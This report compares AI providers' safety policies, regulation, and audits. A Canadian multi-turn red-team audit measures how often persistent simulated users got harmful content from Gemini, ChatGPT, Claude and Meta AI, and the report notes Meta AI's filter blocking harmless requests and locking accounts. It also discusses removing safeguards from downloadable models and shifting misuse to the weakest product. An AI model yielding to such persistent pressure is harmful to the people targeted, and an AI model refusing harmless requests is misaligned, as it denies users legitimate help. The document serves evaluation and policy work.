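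The 14.1% figure comes from a model and weights every combination of networks equally, whereas real hijackers choose their targets. The model correctly flagged about 96% of 318 known incidents, but this test could not show how often the model predicts hijacks that would fail in practice.

The problem may already be near its peak. By the same method, the chance of a hidden hijack was 10.5% in October 2023, when Chen and colleagues counted only 778 networks that filtered, and 14.5% in March 2025, counting both kinds of hijack. They estimate that the chance will fall to about 10% if another tenth of networks start filtering, and to almost nothing once more than 40% do. For this forecast, they treated networks that now filter only some false routes as if they filtered all of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

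Of the networks that filter, 36 large carriers are involved in 80% of the possible hidden hijacks. In the meantime, if these carriers also sent traffic around any network that had passed on a false route, or blocked the traffic when no other path existed, far fewer senders would lose data to a hijacker they could not see.

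## How far safety policies and safeguards differ between AI providers

Network operators that filter internet routes at least agree on what a false route is. AI companies have no similar agreement on what makes a product safe, although many have published safety policies that sound alike. A company's promises may also differ from its internal practices and from how its products behave in tests.

### What the companies promise

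Since September 2023, developers of the most advanced AI models have published frontier safety policies, in which they explain how they will test their models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what they will do if they find them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

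All twelve policies described safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Eight gave conditions for halting a model's development. Amazon and xAI gave conditions for halting a release but not development.

The policies also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind's covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that act against human intentions. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's dealt mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code.

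Even companies that worried about the same danger measured it differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model would give a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta's wording is read literally, a model that only matched the dangerous help already available from a rival's product would not cross Meta's threshold, but it could cross the other two.

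The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had committed to pausing, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's policy also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

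A reasonable argument for such conditions is that if only the most careful company pauses, it falls behind and the danger remains. But when every company's promise depends on its rivals, one careless company can loosen all the others' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause that many companies in several countries would join on verifiable terms, but neither has said what would start or end one.

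### What the law now requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a common standard. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most advanced models to define measurable levels of risk. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign.

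Signing the code does not guarantee that a company follows it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's safety chapter requires companies to say who oversees risk, owns it, supports and monitors its management, and provides assurance that the system works. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI's published policy named no decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body, though xAI may have given the Commission a fuller document.

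The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind companies whether or not they sign the code. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

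The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

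California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each developer describes its own thresholds, so two companies can both obey the law while working to quite different standards. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its own framework. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI.

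The companies have not agreed on what a common standard should contain. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that their proposals varied and lacked clear rules. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

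### What outsiders can see of internal practice

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest recent attempt to compare what companies actually do. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and the institute also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas.

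| Company | Index score | Published its own safety policy | EU code of practice | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Signed, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Not signed | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Not listed | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Not listed | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
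| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Not listed | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Signed | No |

Anthropic scored only a C+, and the bottom three companies failed. Signing the European code is a poor predictor of the score, since Mistral signed all of it and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may have less to hide, but answering may also raise a company's score, because reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. xAI had answered before but did not this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But reviewers also cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

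The reviewers' own views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them are prominent critics of the risks of advanced AI. Their views probably matter most in existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+. But leaving that area out and averaging the other letter grades changes the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart.

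The reviewers' comments give more detail about practice than the scores do. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Its leaders can also overrule its safety advisory group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy.

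The AI Agent Index looks at products instead of companies. It covers 30 AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms. A Cambridge-led team looked for 45 items of information about each agent in public sources and correspondence with developers, using what was available at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 198 of the 1,350 items, or 15%.

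The companies were less open about safety than that average suggests. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no outside test results for 23. Only four agents had their own formal safety report. Agents that browse the web were missing 64% of their safety information, compared with 43% for chat agents, even though browser agents act with less supervision.

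Most of the agents from outside China run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so their developers can point to safety tests of the underlying model. But those tests, like a safety mark that covers only part of a product, would miss dangers that an agent's tools, memory and permission to act can create.

Like the company grades, these counts miss practices that developers don't publish. A regulator can find out more by demanding answers. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four AI companion services, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, to describe their practices over the previous three months.

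Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI all told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that they considered self-harm material unlawful or harmful. But eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected such material in their messages. Chai and Nomi did not, and Chub AI did not look for it. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia, and the other three have made or promised improvements.

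### Four chatbots under the same test

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI behaved when tested in May and June 2026 on harms named in Bill C-34. This Canadian online safety bill, introduced that June, would impose duties directly on chatbot companies. The tests covered sexual images made without consent, bullying of children, child self-harm, hatred, violence and terrorism. The researchers left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status.

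The auditors turned the six harms into ten objectives and tried each one three times in English and three times in French, for 60 attempts per system. An AI model played a determined user who pressed for harmful content over up to 20 messages. Another AI model, from a company outside the audit, judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its judgements. An attempt counted as successful only if the chatbot complied fully.

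The researchers tested three of the chatbots through both the public app and the developer access that other companies use to build products on the same models. Meta AI had no public developer access at the time. Overall, 145 of the 420 attempts succeeded, or about one in three.

| Chatbot | Successful attempts through the app | Successful attempts through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 40 of 60 (67%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |
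| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| Claude | 4 of 60 (7%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Meta AI | 3 of 60 (5%) | – |

These rates apply to someone who keeps pushing for harmful content. They do not show how often an ordinary user comes across it.

The policy memo that accompanies the audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, describes a "fortyfold gap between products". That figure compares two different kinds of system, Gemini's app and Claude's developer access. Between the apps alone, the largest gap is about thirteenfold. The fortyfold figure also depends on a single success in 60 attempts, which could easily have been none or three. The memo's claim that Claude refused every version of the requests is also wrong, since five of the 120 attempts on its two systems succeeded. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 40 successes and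 three or four.

It is harder to say how much protection the apps add. ChatGPT's app resisted more attempts than its developer access did, but the app mostly ran a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, so either the model or the app's own filters could explain the difference. Gemini's app added no measurable protection. Steel and colleagues reached the developer systems through an intermediary company, which might also have affected the results.

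Meta AI's low rate of harmful answers came mainly from a filter that shut down 87% of the conversations. The filter usually acted on harmless opening messages, and it often locked the account for 24 hours. The audit counted harmful answers but not harmless requests that a chatbot refused, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Claude's app reached a similar rate without its filter stopping any conversations.

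Results also varied by type of harm. ChatGPT's app helped with non-consensual sexual images in all six attempts, and Claude's did in four, its only failures. Both apps did things like point to image-making tools, which was less directly dangerous than the detailed self-harm content that Gemini's app sometimes produced.

Claude's app offered a helpline or similar support in 11 of 12 conversations about self-harm, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five. Meta AI's filter stopped most of these conversations before the chatbot could offer support. Across all the systems, 49 self-harm conversations included a helpline number, and three of those also contained the harmful content.

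### Safeguards that change from one attempt to the next

During the audit, Google released a new version of the Gemini model that the researchers were testing through developer access. They repeated all 60 attempts on it. The overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but the results for particular harms changed a great deal.

| Harm | Successful attempts, older Gemini model | Successful attempts, newer Gemini model |
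|---|---|---|
| Child self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism, in English | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Non-consensual sexual images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The newer model was also less resistant in English, where the success rate rose from 57% to 77%, but more resistant in French, where it fell from 60% to 47%. Some of these changes could be chance, since there were only a few attempts per harm. But a company that looked only at the overall rate could have missed a serious new weakness in how its model handled the bullying of children.

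The same product could also give different results on the same day. Steel and colleagues repeated each combination of system, language and objective up to three times, and in 27% of combinations some attempts succeeded while others failed. This happened in half of the combinations for Gemini, 35% for ChatGPT, 10% for Meta AI and 5% for the Claude model. The AI playing the user wrote new messages each time, so some of the variation came from the test itself. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a product will refuse the next time.

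Other tests have found large differences. Steel and colleagues describe a 2026 study, *Killer Apps*, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to ask ten AI platforms for help planning violence. Eight regularly helped.

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models with 250 prompts covering ten areas, including self-harm and hate speech. Each prompt was a single message, so the test was closer to ordinary use than the Canadian audit was. However, Contreras generated the prompts with his company's software, which he used to make them difficult on purpose. The safest model gave acceptable answers 86.2% of the time, and the least safe did so 52.4% of the time.

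Scores varied even more by subject than by model, averaging 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. These figures warrant some caution. Contreras's company sells safety tests, and he wrote the ten rules himself, so a low score could mean that a model broke a rule its maker had never adopted.

### One standard or several

The companies' standards for catastrophic risks use similar words, but they cover different dangers, set thresholds in different ways and attach different conditions to a pause. A buyer who knows only that two companies have a "frontier safety framework" cannot assume that they have promised the same thing. Nobody can calculate what share of the companies comply either, because they have no common rule to follow.

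For the harms tested in the Canadian audit, the companies come closer to having one standard that they apply unevenly. All four train their models to refuse harmful requests, and none claims that its chatbot should help a child self-harm. If the rule is that a chatbot should not provide the tested content even to someone who persists, Gemini's app complied 33% of the time in the audit, ChatGPT's 62%, Claude's 93% and Meta AI's 95%. Compliance is probably higher in ordinary use, because most people don't try to get around the safeguards.

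The companies' more formal commitments do little to close that gap. All four companies have frontier safety policies and signed the Seoul commitments, but these deal with catastrophes. None of the four has signed Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, which has been in place since 2023 and has dozens of signatories. Users also can't easily find out which safeguards they are getting. Of the four, only Anthropic says publicly which kind of filter it runs on its own chatbot.

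### When products should differ

Some variation is reasonable. Contreras argues that safety depends on a product's purpose, its legal setting and the culture of its users. A chatbot for hospital pharmacists needs to discuss fatal doses, while a homework helper for 12-year-olds does not. Strict filters also have drawbacks, such as locking a user out of Meta AI for a day over a harmless question.

Mistral makes a similar case for models that anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that business customers can add the controls their setting requires, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair objection to grading every developer as if it ran a public chatbot. But it holds only if customers add those controls, and eSafety's findings on companion services show that a company selling directly to the public may have very few. Similarly,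 weaker default safeguards for developer access make sense for an experienced security firm but can leave the users of a careless app exposed.

Companies can also reach similar results by different methods. Claude relied mainly on the model's training to refuse, while Meta AI relied on a separate filter, and both resisted at least 93% of attempts in their apps. A common standard could require a result like that and let each company choose its method.

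Differences in safeguards are easier to defend when they match differences in who uses the product. Anthropic restricts Claude's app to adults, while Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13. Gemini's ordinary app was nevertheless far more permissive than Claude's in the audit. Gemini's supervised child accounts have extra filters, which the audit did not test. However, none of the four companies verifies age at sign-up, so a child who enters a false birthdate can get the ordinary version.

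## What uneven AI safeguards do to users and to misuse

Differences between AI companies' safeguards can hurt users who expect a weakly protected product to be as safe as a strongly protected one. For example, a mother who thinks a chatbot keeps young children out may supervise her son less closely than she would if she knew he could get in with a false birthdate. The differences can also make misuse harder to prevent, because someone who wants harmful help can leave a strict chatbot for a lax one.

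The baseline for both problems is a world in which no chatbot has safeguards and users know it. All the best-known chatbots refuse some requests, so researchers can't compare their users with people in that world. They can only check whether each step that would lead to harm occurs.

### What people believe about chatbots

Some users think the law protects their conversations more than it does. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support, for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. Seven assumed that what they typed was covered by health-privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American law that binds doctors and therapists. HIPAA does not apply to most chatbot companies.

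Twenty-one interviews can't show how common this mistake is. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that the authorities can demand AI chats with a subpoena, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store and disclose chats. DuckDuckGo sells a rival AI service that it advertises as private, so it has an interest in alarming people. People who don't know about subpoenas also don't necessarily believe that chats are confidential, since many may never have thought about it.

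Most people are wary about privacy. Only 14% of DuckDuckGo's respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. In a survey by Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit, 84% of parents and 76% of children aged 12 to 17 worried about AI misusing children's data.

It is less clear whether people assume somebody has tested a chatbot, because surveys tend to ask what people want. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 82% of respondents in Britain supported mandatory safety testing. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) found that 91% of 1,000 British parents thought a recognised safety mark for AI toys would be important. BSI is Britain's national standards body and sells product certification, so it would benefit from such a mark. AI toys can already carry the CE mark, which covers dangers such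 as choking. A parent could mistake it for approval of what the toy says, but BSI doesn't report asking parents about this.

Parents can't assume that chatbots remove young children. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity for *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), using messages such as "i am 9 years old". All five companies' policies bar children under 13, apart from those with supervised Gemini accounts. When a message gave the user's age directly, the chatbots estimated it correctly at least 93% of the time, but none blocked a child. The four companion services that eSafety questioned also lacked robust age checks, relying on app-store ratings or the user's own word. Character.AI and Nomi have since made or promised improvements.

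Children also take serious problems to chatbots. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety. Of those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 20% had asked it for advice about their mental health or wellbeing. In a British poll of children aged 11 to 16, described in The Star's *My child says an AI chatbot is their friend* (2026), 17% said that talking to AI felt safer than talking to a person. According to Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, two in five children who use chatbots have no concerns about following their advice, rising to half among vulnerable children.

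These answers may not show misplaced trust. "Safer" may only mean that a chatbot won't laugh or tell a teacher. One woman told Kwesi and colleagues that she felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it wouldn't judge her. Children who follow a chatbot's advice without concern may mostly be asking about homework. But only a third of the 1,204 American children in another survey by Common Sense Media knew that AI cannot reliably tell fact from fiction, so many of them probably trust its answers too much.

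A child who correctly believes that a chatbot will refuse to describe methods of self-harm could also wrongly conclude that it is a good place to turn in a crisis. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) points out that a reply can avoid all prohibited content and still be dismissive or badly suited to a vulnerable young person.

### Whether trust in one chatbot carries over to another

Someone who has seen one chatbot refuse dangerous requests might reasonably expect the next one to refuse them too, but the evidence that people do this is thin. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research finding that people carried their expectations from one task to another within the same AI system and revised them only slowly. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites a finding that customers' trust in a company's service chatbot depends on their trust in the company. People could therefore trust a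 chatbot because a bank or university offers it, even though it runs on someone else's model. Neither finding is about trust carrying over from one AI company's product to a rival's.

Some users do tell the companies apart. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude almost exclusively for questions about mental health and wellness, because of ChatGPT's reputation and because they thought Anthropic protected privacy better. But this person knew more than most about the companies' policies. One of DuckDuckGo's six facts was that the settings for deleting chats vary by provider, so at least 43% of adults did not know that. A man who had used both Gemini and Copilot told Kwesi and colleagues that he expected chatbots to "follow the same laws and procedures" as a counsellor.

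People who don't know that providers' safeguards differ can't adjust their trust when they switch. How much this matters depends on how much they trusted chatbots to begin with. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots but that Americans are deeply sceptical of AI. A user who distrusts every chatbot equally won't rely too much on a bad one, though she may take unnecessary precautions with a good one.

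### Whether these beliefs change behaviour

Ten of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed tried to protect themselves, for example by leaving out names or presenting their problems as a fictional character's. They said they then felt far more comfortable making emotional disclosures. This looks like risk compensation, but it may be sensible, because a leaked conversation does less damage without a name in it. Other precautions probably helped less, such as one man's use of a virtual private network, which can hide his internet address but doesn't stop the chatbot company from reading what he types. The interviewers had no records of the chats, so they couldn't check whether people disclosed more.

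People also disclose a lot without feeling protected. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. On average, the users doubted that their conversations would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Seven of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees acknowledged that sharing could harm them but cared more about immediate relief. If they understood the risk, their choice doesn't show that they were worse off, and better information might not have changed it.

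Visible refusals can reduce what users disclose to an AI. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one survey respondent had been tempted to talk to an AI about sex but said "the guardrails currently prevent such discussions". This is one anecdote, and the refusals may have stopped the conversation without changing how much the person trusted the AI on other subjects.

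Warnings might have a similar effect, but companies use them unevenly. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, only Gemini prominently tells users not to enter confidential information. A company could test whether such a warning works by showing it to a random half of its users and measuring how often each half enters personal details. Comparing Gemini's users with ChatGPT's wouldn't show this, because different people choose each product.

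The evidence on supervision is just as indirect. In BSI's survey, 54% of parents said they would be likely to let their child play unsupervised with an AI toy, slightly more than the 51% who would allow unsupervised play in the street. Yet 78% worried that AI devices might answer sensitive questions in ways they couldn't oversee. Many of the parents who would leave a child alone with the toy must therefore have reasons besides trust. Some parents don't know there is anything to supervise. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) found that 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had.

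Flawed parental controls could leave a child worse off than no controls if they lead parents to supervise less. FOSI's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports that tests of ChatGPT's controls with a simulated teenager's account found risky content, weak age checks and delays before the controls took effect. FOSI did not test how parents responded to the controls.

These studies show that some users hold false beliefs and that many take risks, but not that the beliefs cause the risk-taking. None of them randomly gave some people a safety claim, a warning or a parental control and compared their behaviour with everyone else's.

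### What the lawsuits allege

Character.AI has faced lawsuits in the United States alleging links between its chatbots and teenagers' suicides, and in November 2025 it barred minors from open-ended chat, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media. Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers.

These are unproven allegations. Even if a court finds that a chatbot contributed to a death, it may not need to decide whether parents believed the company's safety claims, whether they supervised less as a result, or whether their children would have been safer if the company had made none.

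### How misuse moves to the weakest product

Someone who wants harmful content on purpose doesn't have to trust any chatbot. If one refuses, she can ask another. Suppose that four products give in to a certain harmful request 2%, 20%, 33% and 67% of the time, and that one product's answer tells us nothing about the others'. These rates are invented. A person who tries each product once fails only if all four refuse, so her chance of success is

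1 − (0.98 × 0.80 × 0.67 × 0.33)

or about 83%. The four apps' success rates in the Canadian audit would give about 82% by the same method.

If the maker of the 20% product cuts its rate to 2%, her chance falls only to about 79%. If the maker of the 67% product cuts its rate to 2% instead, her chance falls to about 49%. The first change multiplies the chance that all four products refuse by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, while the second multiplies it by 0.98/0.33, or about 3. A regulator who wants to stop determined misuse should therefore start with the weakest product.

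A person who knows which product has the weakest safeguards can skip the others. If a single attempt on that product succeeds 67% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time, which is a higher chance than one attempt on each of the four products gives. Even on the strictest product, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts may be harder, because a company can lock the account of somebody who keeps asking.

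In this example, displacement reduces the benefit of safeguards but cannot make misuse more common than it would be without any. If no product had safeguards and all of them complied with every request, the person attempting misuse would succeed on the first try. Displacement also leaves the victim the same here, whereas with insecure devices it can shift the harm to someone else. Hackers who give up on a secure camera may break into another owner's, but a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her suffers much the same harm whichever chatbot he used.

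Displacement can still increase harm when it sends vulnerable users to a more dangerous service. A distressed teenager who lost access to Character.AI's open-ended chat might have moved to one of the companion services that eSafety found did not direct users to help. Suppose those services are three times as risky for teenagers, and that teenagers who don't move to them stop using companions and face no risk from them. Barring minors from the safer service then raises the overall risk if more than a third of them move. Neither eSafety nor Robb reports how many did.

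### Overlapping failures and the effort of searching

The 83% figure assumes that the products fail independently. But different companies train their models on much of the same text, so a trick that works on one may well work on another. In the extreme case, every request that gets past a strict product also gets past all the laxer ones. Someone who tries all four would then succeed 67% of the time, the same as with the weakest alone. Strengthening the weakest product would cut that chance to 33%, but strengthening the 20% product would not reduce it.

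The products' weaknesses may overlap somewhat, since in the Canadian audit the one kind of request that got past Claude's app always got past ChatGPT's. But each product could also answer requests that the others refuse, in which case trying all four could succeed more than 83% of the time.

Searching also takes effort, and some people give up. If people try the four products in random order and half of those still searching quit after each refusal, about 48% succeed instead of 83%. Strict products are therefore most useful against passing impulses. A teenager angry with a classmate may not bother to open a second app, but a blackmailer probably will. Published audits may make the search easier by naming the most permissive product, although they also put pressure on its maker.

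### Models that anyone can download

Some companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. People can then run the model on their own computers, where its maker can't see their requests, close their accounts or force them to install a safer version. They can also modify the model so that it refuses less.

*The Safety Divide* tested 17 such models for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial and for instructions on making explosives. The researchers scored each model out of 100, mainly by searching its answers for phrases typical of refusals, evasions and harmful content. Excluding one OpenAI model that refused almost everything, the scores ranged from 57 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's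 Phi-4. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which people cannot download, scored 94 and 75 respectively.

Downloadable models therefore don't always have weaker safeguards at release. The comparison is rough, though, because a search for words such as "weapon" can miscount a harmless answer, as ADL acknowledges. ADL also suggests that GPT-5 scored lower partly because its maker designed it to give safe partial answers instead of refusing. The bigger difference is that users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards after release.

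Suppose someone has altered a downloadable model so that it complies 95% of the time. Adding it to the four products raises the chance of success from 83% to about 99%. Cutting the rate for the weakest company's chatbot from 67% to 2% then lowers that chance only to about 97%, which makes little difference to a person who can run the altered model.

Running a large model takes suitable equipment and some skill, and the answers may not be much use. One of ADL's prompts asked for the addresses of the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. The models gave harmful answers 44% of the time, but nearly all the addresses from Gemma-3 were wrong. More capable models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much a model adds to the danger.

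### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

Safeguards on some products still protect people who don't shop around. A lonely teenager who mentions self-harm to the chatbot she already uses for homework isn't looking for the most permissive one. Her risk depends on that product alone, so the benefit of safeguarding a product depends heavily on how many people use it.

The table compares her with someone who deliberately tries all four products. The last column covers a case in which 70% of people use the 20% product, 10% use each of the others, and each person asks once.

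| Safeguards | Tries all four, failures independent | Tries all four, failures overlap completely | Uses only one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 83% | 67% | 24% |
| 20% product improved to 2% | 79% | 67% | 12% |
| 67% product improved to 2% | 49% | 33% | 18% |

Improving safeguards on the popular product halves the rate of harmful answers for people who use only one product, but it barely affects determined misusers. Improving the product with the weakest safeguards does far more to reduce misuse, but less for everyone else. A regulator with limited staff may have to decide which kind of harm matters more. For self-harm, accidental harm probably matters more, because many people at risk never set out to defeat a safeguard. For help with a biological weapon, the most weakly safeguarded model that can provide such help matters most, because a single determined person could do enormous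 damage.

The last column also assumes that safeguards don't change what people do. If a chatbot without safeguards would again always give in, the break-even condition implies that users of the 2% product would have to become 50 times as likely to ask for something harmful before they were worse off than with no safeguards. For users of the 67% product, the figure is only about 1.5 times. So if misplaced trust leaves anyone worse off, it is most likely to be people who use the weakest product and think it is as safe as the best.

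Australia may soon provide a better test of whether rules help. Herbert and colleagues finished their survey on 4 March 2026, five days before new Australian codes on AI services and age-restricted material took effect. Of the children who had used AI assistants or companions, 20% reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, and 6% had received harmful advice. Repeating the survey would show whether those figures had changed, but other product changes could also affect them. It would compare the codes with the companies' earlier safeguards rather than with no safeguards. To detect misplaced trust, researchers would also have to ask whether parents had begun to supervise less because they had heard about the codes.

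## Audits, revocation and other ways to prevent the harm

A regulator can reduce the harm from a partly enforced standard by raising compliance or by correcting what users believe. In the earlier break-even example, where 30% of products complied but users believed 90% did, inspectors would have to raise compliance to about 52% to bring the risk back down to the baseline. Telling users the true figure would cut the risk to about 6% below the baseline, even if no product improved.

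### What it takes to make a vendor comply

Suppose that a vendor saves an amount g by ignoring the standard, loses F if somebody catches it, and gets caught with probability p. Its expected loss from cheating is pF, so it does better to comply when

p ≥ g / F

If cheating saves $200,000 and getting caught costs $1 million, the chance of detection has to be at least 20%.

If the amounts vendors save by not complying are spread evenly between nothing and $400,000, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make only a quarter of them comply, those who save $100,000 or less. Half comply at a 20% chance, and all of them at 40%. To pass the break-even share of 52%, the regulator needs a detection rate of about 21%.

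Bigger fines can make up for fewer inspections. A 5% chance of losing $4 million would deter a vendor that saves $200,000 by cheating. But a company can't lose more than it has. If the vendor is worth only $250,000, the chance of detection has to be 80%, however large the fine is. Revoking a certification mark has a similar limit, because the vendor loses only what the mark was worth. If cheating saves $200,000 and the mark is worth $100,000, the vendor will cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

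Detection also depends on the auditor's honesty. If an auditor visits every vendor but reports only one violation in ten, the chance of detection is 10%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The penalties included banning a dishonest auditor and cutting off a factory's water and electricity. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as TRUSTe's members paid TRUSTe. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

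In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half the factories kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned more.

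Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The table covers all the pollutants. The figures for the new system are the old system's figures plus the paper's estimated effects.

| | Old system | New system |
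|---|---|---|
| Readings that met the standard, according to the engineers | 56% | about 62% |
| Readings that met the standard, according to the auditors | 85% | about 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | about 5 points |

The new system did more to correct the reports than to raise compliance. It cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the share of readings that met the standard rose much less, and that rise was only marginally significant. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

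Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors can win business through a reputation for leniency. Without repeat measurements, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor can't afford to do the work.

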